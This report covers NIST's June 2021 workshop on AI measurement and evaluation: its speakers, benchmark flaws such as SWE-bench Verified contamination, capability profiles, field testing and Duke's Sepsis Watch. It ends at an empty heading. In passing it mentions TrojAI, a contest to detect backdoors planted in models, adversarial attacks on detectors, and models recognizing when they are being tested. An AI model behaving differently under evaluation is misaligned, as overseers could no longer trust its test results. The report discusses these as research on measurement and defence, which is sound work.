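# The NIST AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop of June 2021

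## Why NIST held the workshop and who took part

The AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop was an online meeting about how to test artificial intelligence systems and judge the value of the results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's agency for measurement science and technical standards, held it from June 15 to 17, 2021, with three keynotes and twelve panels. NIST is a non-regulatory agency that publishes guidance, which companies mostly adopt by choice, and tests systems that outside developers submit. It has tested AI since the late 1960s, when it began measuring automated fingerprint identification. By 2021 it had run hundreds of evaluations on thousands of systems, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft paper it sent out before the workshop.

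### The mandate and the workshop series

Congress had just enlarged NIST's role in AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense authorization act, according to notes in the U.S. Code. NIST's *A Report to Congress*, of March 2022, lists the agency's new duties. NIST was to advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI. It was also to support a framework for reducing the risks of deploying AI, technical standards for trustworthy AI, and standards for testing training data and applications for bias. In a clause reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, Congress also gave NIST two years to work on a voluntary risk management framework. That framework had to contain common definitions of explainability, safety, privacy, robustness, fairness and several other qualities, few of which had an accepted test. The deadline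 may explain the timing of the workshop, though NIST did not make that connection when advertising the event.

NIST gave two legal grounds for the workshop. NIST (2021) cited Executive Order 13859 in its May 26 announcement. This presidential order on AI leadership had led to a federal plan for AI standards in 2019. NIST wrote on its event page, *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop*, that it had the task "by statute". The two grounds are compatible because Congress had by then put into law much of what the order had started.

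The workshop came late in a series that NIST opened on August 6, 2020 with a webinar, *Exploring AI Trustworthiness*. NIST conceded in the invitation that there was little agreement on what trustworthy AI is, and said in the opening remarks that it aimed to define the building blocks of trustworthiness "in terms that are ultimately measurable". A workshop on bias followed on August 18, and one on explainable AI in January 2021. Between those two workshops, Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told FedScoop (2020) that she hoped the program would end in a resource center, "a metrologist's guide to AI". Metrology is the science of measurement, including the uncertainty of measured values.

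In March 2021 the National Academies ran another workshop, sponsored by NIST. The planning committee closed it with four themes, and *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), the National Academies' proceedings, puts a broader idea of "measurement" first. Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley wanted tools for examining sociotechnical systems, meaning a technology together with the people and organization that use it. Jeannette Wing of Columbia University accepted that many attributes of trustworthiness might never have a formal metric, but wanted researchers to find metrics for as many as they could. These positions differ somewhat, and the disagreement carried over to the June workshop.

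NIST set itself five goals for June:

- to identify what people need AI measurement for, and which gaps in knowledge or practice stand in the way;
- to get advice on where NIST should put its effort;
- to find particular users and applications in need of testing;
- to collect best practices;
- to build a community around the subject.

Each day began with a keynote, followed by four panels. Each panel had a moderator and three to six speakers, who made opening remarks and then took questions. Participants could also ask questions and post references in a Slack workspace, and NIST incorporated some of that chat into its *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*.

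### The read-ahead draft

The draft paper is dated June 14, the day before the workshop opened. The planning team of AIME (AI Measurement and Evaluation), the NIST work area behind the event, wrote it. They began with the complaint that organizations were deploying AI for consequential purposes without effectively measuring crucial properties of the systems. They wrote that in several cases organizations had spent money on a system, then abandoned or suspended it when problems appeared, but they didn't name any of these cases.

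NIST had four objectives. It would define and analyze metrics and measurement methods for specified properties, and prepare the accompanying data sets. It would help others measure by publishing software and guidance and by hosting tests. It would also contribute to voluntary standards and build a community of people working on AI measurement.

The planning team also acknowledged that NIST's past tests had typically measured accuracy (how often a system is right) and robustness (how well that performance holds up under conditions such as noise or unfamiliar data). In a footnote, NIST noted exceptions, such as its measurements of bias in face recognition. The team saw two ways to assess the newer properties. Researchers could write a property as a mathematical objective or constraint, which developers could then also train their systems to meet, or they could devise some other explicit check,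 which the team called a "litmus test", of how far a system has the property.

The glossary at the end of the draft distinguishes four terms that people often confuse. For example, suppose the testers of an email filter have 200 messages, 40 of which are spam.

- A *metric* is a rule that turns the system's outputs into a number or a category. Here it could be the share of messages that the filter sorts correctly.
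- A *measurement method* is the written procedure for taking the measurement: how the testers pick the 200 messages, who decides which ones are spam, how often they run the filter.
- A *measurement* is one application of that metric to one system by that method. If the filter catches 28 of the 40 spam messages and wrongly flags 4 of the 160 good ones, it sorts 28 + 156 = 184 correctly, and the result is 92%.
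- An *evaluation* is the whole package, with the task, data, metric, method, system description, results and analysis.

In the draft's best-known claim, the planning team said it did not believe anyone could develop one meaningful metric or method for all of AI, because applications, settings and properties of interest vary too much. Even the spam filter needs more than one number. It sorts 92% of messages correctly but catches only 70% of spam (28 of 40), while a filter that flags nothing would sort 80% correctly and catch none. Someone who worries about fraud will want a different metric from someone who worries about losing a job offer. The team concluded that NIST should do fundamental metrology and build evaluations where the need was greatest, since it could never cover each application separately.

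The 92% figure is itself an estimate. If the 200 messages are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200), or about 1.9 percentage points, so the filter's true rate is plausibly between 88% and 96%. The glossary doesn't define uncertainty, although NIST mentions its own software for estimating it elsewhere in the draft. The planning team offered these definitions for use only within the document, and the vocabulary remained unsettled. On the last day, the psychologist Robert Hoffman still listed the distinction between a measure and a metric among the issues that had come up.

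### Who spoke

NIST's agenda lists 44 people for 45 panel seats because Jane Pinelis, who ran AI testing at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, sat on both the first and last panels. The table groups the panelists by affiliation.

| Type | Number | Panelists |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | Jack Clark (Anthropic); Rachel Bellamy, Pin-Yu Chen, Michael Hind (IBM); Lora Aroyo, Madeleine Clare Elish, David Pitman (Google); Eric Horvitz, Emre Kiciman, Harsha Nori (Microsoft); Clarence Agbi (Brex); Ben Carterette (Spotify); David Ferrucci (Elemental Cognition); Sergey Karayev (Turnitin); Sven Krasser (CrowdStrike); Josh Tobin (Gantry) |
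| Universities | 11 | Kamalika Chaudhuri (UC San Diego); Marzyeh Ghassemi (Toronto, MIT); Tom Goldstein (Maryland); Matthias Hein (Tübingen); José Hernández-Orallo (València); Percy Liang (Stanford); Nicolas Papernot (Toronto); Daniela Rus (MIT); Shibani Santurkar (MIT, Stanford); Ludwig Schmidt (Washington); Sameer Singh (UC Irvine) |
| Defense and intelligence bodies and their research centers | 7 | Matt Gaston (Software Engineering Institute); Chuck Howell (MITRE); Sanjeev Mohindra (MIT Lincoln Laboratory); Jane Pinelis (Joint Artificial Intelligence Center); Douglas Reynolds (National Security Agency, MIT Lincoln Laboratory); Bill Scherlis (DARPA); Richard Tatum (US Navy) |
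| NIST | 6 | Peter Bajcsy, Jonathan Fiscus, Jonathon Phillips, Michael Sharp, Ellen Voorhees, Megan Zimmerman |
| Nonprofits | 3 | Robert Hoffman (Institute for Human and Machine Cognition); Chris Meserole (Brookings Institution); Deborah Raji (Mozilla Foundation) |
| European Commission | 1 | Salvatore Scalzo |

Nine of the sixteen company speakers came from IBM, Google and Microsoft. Civil society was barely represented. Brookings is a think tank and Hoffman's institute does research, which leaves Raji, who had also worked with the Algorithmic Justice League on how outsiders can audit systems they cannot access. The agenda lists no civil-rights, consumer or labor organizations, though several panels dealt with loan decisions, hiring and medical care.

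The agenda also included few people from developers of very large general-purpose models. Clark, whose company was months old, spoke about testing what he called frontier models. Nobody from OpenAI or DeepMind was on the agenda, though OpenAI had released GPT-3 a year earlier. Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain, then a separate lab from DeepMind, was a moderator. Most speakers were thinking of narrower systems, such as image classifiers, fraud and malware detectors, hospital alarms and search engines.

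### Why officials wanted better measurement

Two of the three keynote speakers were White House officials. The third, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, talked about ImageNet, the image benchmark she had created. Jason Matheny, deputy assistant to the President for technology and national security, opened the first day by arguing that progress in AI had depended on how people measure performance and set standards for it. He saw early uses in the government's back offices (finance, contracts and logistics), where the security risk is lower, and in cybersecurity and scientific research.

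Matheny then listed five technical challenges: working out what causes an event, explaining to a human why a system produced its result, coping with rare and extreme events, resisting spoofing and other deliberate attacks, and protecting privacy. He linked the difficulty with rare events to the common practice of optimizing machine-learning systems for the average case. For example, a system that handles 9,990 routine cases correctly but fails in all 10 dangerous ones is still 99.9% accurate. Putting a human in charge would not necessarily solve this, because people also neglect improbable disasters, as Matheny said in answer to a question. He hoped that better-trained models could help them. In NIST's summary of the talk, he does not propose a way to measure any of the five challenges.

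On the third day, Lynne Parker, director of the National AI Initiative Office, discussed what has to happen before federal agencies can deploy AI with confidence. She said they need to move from principles to practices to policy. The principles already existed in Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, which required civilian agencies to use AI that is, among other things, lawful, accurate, safe, understandable and regularly monitored. Agencies still lacked practices for applying these principles and checking whether they had met them. Parker pointed to a proposed framework from experts at the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, that sorts the available tools into technical, procedural and educational ones so that users can compare similar tools. Once agencies had such practices, the best ones could become formal policy. She warned that a rule such as "tools must be explainable"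 is almost vacuous. An agency could not tell from it whom the explanation is for or what would count as failing.

On the first panel, Salvatore Scalzo of the European Commission presented the AI law that the Commission had proposed on April 21, 2021. It became the EU's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. Minimal-risk uses would be unrestricted. If a system might pass for a person, as a bot might, people would have to be told about the AI. High-risk uses, such as in medical devices or recruitment, would have to pass a conformity assessment, with technical documentation, registration and monitoring after sale. The proposal would ban a few uses, including social credit scoring. It defined AI broadly and listed the covered techniques in an annex that the Commission could update.

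Scalzo's talk showed a more pressing need for measurement than Parker's. An agency that cannot test for robustness can postpone a purchase, but a company that must demonstrate conformity before it may sell needs a test that both it and the assessor accept. The other speakers on that panel spent much of their time on why such tests were missing. An audience member later asked Parker whether the United States planned anything similar beyond government. She referred to a memo from the previous year that told agencies to plan how they would regulate AI in the private sector.

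### Limits of the record

NIST's summary is the main source for what people said at the workshop. It is organized by panel and contains no agreed findings or recommendations. Each panel's entry opens with a paragraph on what "the panelists" discussed or suggested, which can make one person's view look like the whole panel's. For example, the opening paragraph on Panel 2 attributes to the panelists the point that accuracy does not always imply understanding, but in the speaker-by-speaker notes only Jonathan Fiscus makes it.

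Nobody recorded Panel 8, on the limitations and future of evaluation, and NIST warns of gaps in its summary of that panel. In the account of Matheny's keynote, NIST mistakenly attributes a report on AI to the National Security Council. The report came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a separate advisory body, which NIST names correctly in its reference list. The summary lists Clarence Agbi at Capital One, but the agenda lists him at Brex. In the summary of Panel 12, NIST writes that the panelists found it difficult to argue for savings "with" a baseline, but plainly means "without".

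NIST put no publication date on the summary. The latest access date in its references is June 27, 2021, so its compilers finished it on that day or later. NIST gave no attendance figure in the summary, on the event page or in its report to Congress. In that report, NIST described the workshop's achievements by repeating four of the five advertised goals in nearly the same words, as things the workshop had "helped" it to do.

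## What a benchmark score shows and what it hides

### How NIST ran its own tests

NIST devoted two panels to its own past evaluations. Many of those evaluations were benchmarks, shared tasks and data sets used to score and compare systems. Mark Przybocki, the NIST moderator, described a cycle in which organizers plan the task, prepare the data, run the evaluation, hold a workshop and then start planning again. The format varies with the maturity of the technology. In some evaluations NIST relies on an honor system, and in others developers deliver their systems for testing.

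One well-known product of this cycle is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests for search systems. Ellen Voorhees explained that a TREC test collection has documents, queries and judgments of which documents are relevant to which query. Judging a million documents for each of 50 queries would take 50 million judgments, so TREC pioneered pooling, in which human assessors read only the documents that the competing systems rank highest. If 40 systems each submit their top 100 documents for a query, the assessors read at most 4,000, and fewer where the lists overlap. They treat everything else as irrelevant. Pooling makes large collections practical, but a later system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that none of the 40 ranked in its top 100.

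The FERET face-recognition tests dealt with a different weakness, that developers can tune a system to the test images if they have them. Jonathon Phillips said that the organizers split the images into two sets, giving researchers one for developing their algorithms and withholding the other until a supervised test. According to NIST's draft paper, the agency withheld test data again in TrojAI, a contest to detect malicious behavior planted in a model during training.

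Sequestering test data keeps a test fair among competitors but doesn't make it resemble real use. NIST's testers often gave up that resemblance on purpose. Jonathan Fiscus advised starting with a small, solvable problem and scaling it up as the technology improves. One panelist recalled reducing a task to a very abstract version to make any progress, with the intention of restoring the complexity later.

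Fei-Fei Li's keynote on ImageNet gave examples of what such choices leave out. Asked what she would do differently, she said she would show objects in more cluttered settings, handle privacy better (by blurring faces, for example) and manage bias in the data more carefully. Clutter matters most for interpreting a score, because a system that recognizes a kettle alone in the frame may miss it on a crowded counter, and its accuracy on pictures of isolated objects would not reveal this.

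### From averages to capability profiles

José Hernández-Orallo (2021) generalized this worry in *Panel 6*, his slides for the workshop. Evaluators usually pick a collection of tasks, average a system's results and use the average to predict how it will do on the next task. The prediction is sound if the new task comes from the same mix as the test and the conditions of use stay the same, but he wrote that this is "almost never the case".

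A system's benchmark score depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks in the test. Suppose system A solves 95% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. On a test in which 80% of the tasks are easy, it scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80%. If a customer uses it for work in which only 30% of the tasks are easy, it solves 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 20 = 42.5%. The mix can also change how systems rank. If system B solves 80% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, it gets 76% on the test and 66% in use. A buyer who chooses by test score would pick A, which scores 23.5 percentage points lower than B in use.

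Hernández-Orallo proposed inferring each system's capability profile from its successes and failures on tasks of known difficulty. Evaluators would then profile the demands of a new task in the same terms and compare the two. The idea comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized exams, which puts a person's ability *a* and a question's difficulty *d* on one scale. In the theory's simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)). This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% when ability is two units higher and 12% when it is two units lower. Under this approach, testers should cover the range of capabilities rather than accept the mix in an existing benchmark, and they should publish results for each item. Hernández-Orallo also wanted to stop the replacement of each solved benchmark with a harder one of the same kind,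 as when SuperGLUE followed the language benchmark GLUE.

The invented example makes this proposal look easier than it is, because the labels "easy" and "hard" are already given. With real tasks, someone has to decide which capabilities there are, put each on a scale and work out how much of each a task requires. His slides list this as a requirement without meeting it. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) doubts that anyone could meet it. It argues that benchmarks of general capabilities lack construct validity, which is good evidence that a test measures what it is said to measure. A score of 100% on an exam, for example, doesn't distinguish a student who knows the subject from one who copied the answer key.

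They preferred narrow tests that use rules from experts in the field and generate new cases each time. Their example is Air Canada, which had to honor a discount that its chatbot invented. A tester could generate many difficult customers and check every reply against the airline's written policy. This test would suit the airline well, but it wouldn't help much in predicting how the same model would do at another job.

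Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the most developed reply so far in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 scales of demand, covering kinds of reasoning and knowledge as well as features such as how unusual a question is. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, after a check showed that its ratings agreed closely with a consensus of five people. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly.

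The effect in the invented example also appears with real data. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of a set of natural-science questions correctly, which gave it an ability of 4.3. If the testers repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, its average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

The group also tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. They scored the predictor by how often it ranked a random question the model got right above a random one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 15 models, it averaged 0.84 on familiar benchmarks, 0.81 on tasks it had not seen and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average accuracy scores 0.5, because every question gets the same forecast. A language model trained on the text of the questions matched the ratings on familiar benchmarks but fell to 0.69 on new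 ones.

These results answer much of the objection, and Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the journal *Nature* has since published the paper. But predictions still get worse as tasks become less familiar, and users need them most for unfamiliar tasks. The battery is also limited to text and contains few questions at the top level. The group chose the 18 scales itself, and Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that what counts as an AI capability depends on the operations and scales people use to measure it. Another team could choose different scales and produce a different profile of the same model.

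### Worn-out tests

Ludwig Schmidt of the University of Washington was also worried about ImageNet because researchers use the same public test set again and again, although machine-learning courses teach students to use test sets sparingly. Researchers may then keep systems that do well on it by chance. For example, if 1,000 systems each have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the luckiest will score about 84% on a test of 1,000 items, which would look like progress on a leaderboard.

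In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Schmidt and three colleagues had already tested whether years of reusing a test set had inflated scores. They collected a new test set by the original procedure, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The better systems mostly stayed ahead, so in this case the ranking was more trustworthy than the scores. The team attributed the drop more to slightly harder images than to years of reuse.

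Language models have made the problem worse, because their training data can include the test. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, is a clear example. It has 500 tasks from public Python projects. In each, the model gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI, which released this version in 2024, stopped using it in February 2026. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

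OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function name that was not in the task description, and others checked for features that the description did not include. OpenAI also examined three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so they had been trained on at least part of the benchmark.

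The 59.4% applies only to the troublesome tasks that the reviewers examined, not to all 500. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve those without inside knowledge, a model without such knowledge could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the record. *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the research group Epoch AI, now carries the label "Flawed", though the group had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. Scores also depend partly on the measurement method. They rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its testing software and limits in February 2026.

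NIST's old remedy of hiding the test set would have helped only a little here, because these repairs were on the public internet before anyone made them into a benchmark. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty items. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI retracted its first replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on July 8 after recommending it in February. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, yet the best models had passed 80.3% of all the tasks. Leaked answers may not explain all of that score, because some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that they accept incomplete repairs.

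### Looking behind the average

Several speakers wanted to keep benchmarks but learn more from them. The panel on evaluation design advised breaking results down by subgroup and by combinations of subgroups, such as older women. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who works on machine learning for health, explained that averages are dangerous in a hospital because the patients furthest from the average often belong to minorities whom medicine already serves poorly.

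Breaking a score down by group makes it less precise. If a system is right for 90% of 1,000 patients, the standard error is about 0.9 points. For a group of 50 among them, it is 4.2 points, so a five-point gap between that group and the rest could easily be chance. Testers have to collect extra data on small groups to tell real bias from noise.

Sameer Singh of UC Irvine saw a mismatch between the accuracy of language systems and their behavior in practice. In his behavioral tests, the tester records the system's answer to an example, changes the example in a specific way and checks whether the answer changes as it should. If a program sorts customer reviews into positive and negative, replacing "Boston" with "Denver" should not affect the answer, but adding "not" before "good" should change it. The tester can produce thousands of such pairs without labeling each one by hand, but somebody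 has to think of the change first.

Lora Aroyo of Google looked for unanticipated failures, or "unknown unknowns", which she defined as mistakes that a system makes with high confidence. An organization that sends human reviewers only the cases the system is unsure about will miss these mistakes, which can then cause further errors downstream. Her project CATS4ML recruited people to find such examples and explain why they expected each one to be difficult. The resulting collection contains real failures but cannot show how common they are, because participants searched only for failures.

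In security, even rare failures may be too many, because an attacker chooses the input. If a malware detector catches 99.9% of samples, an attacker who finds one it misses can send that sample to a million computers. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto therefore called for worst-case analysis, and Pin-Yu Chen of IBM said that gains in accuracy do not bring matching gains in robustness against attack. Chen wanted tests to progress from ordinary shifts in the data to single attacks, then combined attacks, and finally robustness in general. A failed attack is weak evidence that a system is secure, since a cleverer one may work.

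Papernot added that most data sets test a model in isolation, so a robust model may still be part of a vulnerable product. Conversely, Sanjeev Mohindra of MIT Lincoln Laboratory noted that an input may fool the model without fooling the people who use it.

Jack Clark said that Anthropic, in its work on large models, had found many somewhat reliable tests more useful than a few very reliable ones, because testing one system in fifty different ways gives a chance to characterize it. This makes sense for a model with thousands of uses, because a perfect test of one skill leaves the others unexamined. But if each test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a flawless system will set off two or three of the fifty on average. And running many tests helps only with errors that the tests do not share. Contaminated training data can inflate many scores at once, and today's models often recognize that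 they are being tested, a problem NIST's summary does not mention.

### The value of a simple score

Fifty results are hard to compare, and some of the same panelists defended simplicity. According to NIST, the panel on metrics said a metric should be as simple as possible, easy to explain and additive, so that results on two small test sets add up to the result on both together. Counts of correct answers are additive. Hernández-Orallo, on the same panel, was asking people to give up additivity by using ability levels, which cannot be added in this way. NIST's notes do not record how the panel dealt with the conflict.

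Douglas Reynolds of the National Security Agency said that a single number also motivates people, and that its real purpose is to spread the best ideas. TREC supports this, since Voorhees credited its common setting with turning a fairly modest government investment into much more research. Harsha Nori of Microsoft made a similar case for benchmarks as a way to compare tools, though he thought that people can measure only what they have defined a metric for. Percy Liang of Stanford suggested starting from the purpose. A test can be crude if it is meant to give researchers an incentive to improve, but not if it is meant to assess a system's absolute quality. Much of the trouble with SWE-bench Verified came from using one score for both purposes.

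Even for ranking, a simple score needs a margin of error. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) compared benchmarks to laboratory instruments, which have a stated precision and a smallest detectable change. They complained that AI researchers often announce that one system beats another without checking whether the data set is precise enough to detect the difference. At a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a one-point lead on its own is weak evidence that one system is better.

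The evaluation-design panel offered a sensible compromise in which researchers in a field would agree on a set of metrics and benchmarks and always report all of them. This keeps results comparable and stops people from reporting only the numbers that make their system look good, but somebody has to keep the set up to date.

### Who gets the data

All of these remedies need data, and the best data are often private. Ghassemi said that US hospitals remove identifying details from patient records to the standard of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and that companies can sometimes buy these records and build very good prediction models with them. Academics often lack large, open data sets of this kind, and she wanted accredited researchers to have access on equal terms. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland agreed that strict ethical standards can keep academics from using data that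 companies already use for research.

Their complaint about unequal treatment is persuasive. If a company may train a diagnostic model on certain records, it is hard to see why an independent tester should not be allowed to check the model on them. But the complaint does not settle how much privacy patients should have. The panel said privacy depends on context, which makes it difficult to certify any data set as safe for every purpose. Privacy also conflicts directly with subgroup testing, because the patients whose results an average hides are often the easiest to identify. A record of a rare disease in a small town may point to one person, and deleting it protects that person but leaves the test unable to show how the model performs on similar patients.

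Synthetic data, which a computer generates, looks like a solution when real data is private, scarce or missing. NIST had run a challenge for methods that de-identify a data set while keeping it useful for analysis. The agency was also studying whether generative models could expand a small labeled sample so that it yields the same confidence intervals as a large one. Emre Kiciman of Microsoft pointed out that we observe only the outcome of the action somebody took. A simulator can also run the action they didn't take, which produces data that no archive contains.

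The last panel was more cautious and said that synthetic data is "not necessarily an answer". Its members preferred altering real examples, by adding cloud cover or dirt on the camera, to generating whole examples from a model, probably because an altered photograph keeps details of the scene that nobody thought to simulate. A generator can only recombine what its makers put in or what it learned from its own data. If a rare group of patients is missing from the original records, synthetic records will not show how a system treats those patients.

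## Testing systems in use and qualities that resist numbers

Even a benchmark with perfect data would measure only part of what a buyer wants to know. Douglas Reynolds distinguished measures of performance, which describe how well the core technology works, from measures of effectiveness, which describe how much it helps with the final task. For a speech recognizer, performance might be the number of words it gets wrong, and effectiveness might be how much sooner an analyst finds the right recording. According to NIST, measures of performance are cheap and easy to repeat, while measures of effectiveness are expensive, hard to repeat and have a less clearly defined objective.

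A system's accuracy and its usefulness can diverge. If a new recognizer halves its errors but still garbles names, an analyst who searches for names gains almost nothing. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) described this gap as arguably still the biggest weakness of benchmarks, which testers can use to check a system's immediate outputs but not how people interpret those outputs and act on them.

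### From the model to the mission

Jane Pinelis described four levels of defense testing, which progress from performance to effectiveness. For example, a program that spots vehicles in drone images could be tested this way.

- *Model.* Testers run the program on sequestered images and measure its accuracy, its precision (the share of its detections that are real vehicles) and its recall (the share of real vehicles it detects).
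- *System integration.* They check that it is reliable, secure and compatible with the rest of the drone. It might fail here because the radio link compresses the images.
- *Human-systems integration.* They check whether operators understand what the program can do and use it sensibly. Operators might switch it off after too many false alarms.
- *Operations.* They check whether the unit accomplishes its mission in realistic conditions, where an enemy may hide the vehicles under nets.

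Richard Tatum of the US Navy explained why testers can't just add up results from a system's parts. His colleagues had struggled to test whole systems, so they split them into smaller capabilities and then had to find out whether tests of those capabilities predicted how the whole system would perform. If a task needs five components to work in sequence, and each works 95% of the time independently of the others, the task succeeds only about 77% of the time. That figure would change if the components tended to fail together.

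The framework already existed when Pinelis presented it. Her organization, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, later became part of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which published frameworks for the same four levels in May 2024 (CDAO, 2024).

### Keeping watch after release

A system that passes all four levels can still get worse. Josh Tobin contrasted the fixed models used in academic research with those that companies retrain regularly because of data drift, a change over time in the data a deployed system receives. In computer security, Sven Krasser's field, attackers cause some of the drift on purpose by inventing new techniques.

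Drift can make a system's results worse even if the system works as before. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of infected patients and wrongly flags 5% of uninfected patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients are infected, it gives 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so 64% of alarms are right. If infections fall to 20 in 1,000, it gives 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so 25% are right.

Eric Horvitz wanted local evaluations and continuous monitoring. Monitoring a model's inputs and outputs takes little effort and can reveal a broken data feed or a sudden jump in alarms, but someone has to establish the true answers to determine whether the alarms are correct. The panel on practical considerations noted that it can be difficult to ensure that a retrained model is better than the one it replaces.

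The same panel wanted a human baseline, a record of how well people do the job before the system is introduced. Without one, an organization can hardly show that the system has saved time or money. The system does not always have to beat the baseline. A document sorter that is slightly less accurate than people may be worth having if it is much cheaper and its mistakes are harmless. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 32.4% included a human baseline.

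Clarence Agbi added that companies judge models by business results, and keep poor ones that work well enough and make money. This can be rational. A weak fraud detector that saves $400,000 a year and costs $100,000 to run earns more than a better one that saves $500,000 and costs $300,000. But the calculation leaves out customers whose legitimate payments the detector blocks, unless they complain or leave. Agbi, who had worked in highly regulated industries, said companies there cannot deploy a system without considering its effects on users.

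### Sepsis Watch, from model to patient

Madeleine Clare Elish gave the workshop a detailed example from Duke University's hospital, where she had shadowed a nurse who used Sepsis Watch. The system warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection and the leading cause of death in US hospitals. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system works. The paper's authors, including Elish, belonged to the team that developed and evaluated the tool.

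1. *Model.* Every hour, a deep-learning model estimates each emergency patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within four hours. Separate software checks every five minutes whether the patient already meets them.
2. *Nurse.* A specialized nurse, who may be elsewhere in the hospital, follows the results on a tablet. Patients with a risk score above 60% appear in red, and those who already meet the criteria in black. The nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the emergency doctor.
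3. *Doctor.* The doctor decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis.
4. *Patient.* Emergency staff carry out the tests and give the antibiotics, while the nurse tracks whether they complete each step on time.

The Sepsis Watch team put a nurse between the model and the doctor because an earlier alert system had worn out the staff. That system had fired more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff canceled 86% of its notifications. Clinical leaders agreed to limit Sepsis Watch to four high-risk alerts an hour (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*).

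An accurate prediction can fail to help at any of the later steps. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven doctors. Nurses who had little information about a patient often waited for more before phoning. A doctor busy with a resuscitation might be out of reach for an hour or two. Other calls got through but told the doctor nothing new. One doctor reported that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The model's inputs included treatments and tests that doctors order when they suspect sepsis, so some of its accuracy may have come from detecting the doctors' own suspicions, which would not make it more effective.

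The hospital had needed the most help with the last step. Clinicians told the designers that most treatment failures came from poor follow-up, and the baseline figures were consistent with this. Before the launch, 90% of 1,377 sepsis patients had blood cultures taken within three hours, but only 62% received antibiotics in that time. At first, the Sepsis Watch nurse phoned a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on. The team later had the Sepsis Watch nurse call the bedside nurse directly, an improvement they would not have found by testing the model.

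Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 patients who will develop sepsis. The nurse phones the doctor promptly for 90% of those patients, the doctor acts in time on 60% of the calls, and staff complete treatment on time in 80% of those cases. About 35 patients would benefit. A better model that flags 90 patients would raise that number to 39. Keeping the old model but having doctors act in time on 80% of calls would raise it to 46.

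This supports Robert Hoffman's claim that evaluators must measure the whole work system, not just the person and the machine separately. A test of the model alone would not reveal that the doctor was unreachable, nor would a test of the doctor reveal that the call was redundant. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, cite a stronger principle from sociotechnical theory, that improving only the technical side tends to create unplanned interactions that harm the whole. Separate tests are still necessary because, if patients fare no better, a test of the whole system won't show which step failed.

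Evaluators also have to choose which outcome to measure. The main outcome in Duke's planned trial was whether patients received the recommended treatment on time, which is only a proxy for recovery. In *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) studied 114 US hospitals before and after the government began measuring compliance with this treatment. Testing increased, but the combined rate of death and discharge to hospice did not change.

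The 2020 implementation study contained no outcome data, but a later study measured outcomes for a similar system at two San Diego emergency departments. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) found that compliance rose by 5.0 percentage points and deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 points, although nurses reported telling the doctor in only about 55% of cases. The result is encouraging, but other changes at the hospitals may have contributed, because the study compared periods before and after the system was introduced.

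A successful warning also makes the data less reliable for later tests. If doctors treat a patient early and sepsis never develops, the record looks the same as a false alarm. A model retrained on such records could learn to stop giving its most useful warnings. Sendak and colleagues left this problem to future research. Their project had already taken about 8,000 hours of staff time, which shows why organizations are tempted to stop at measures of performance.

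### Trust and trustworthiness

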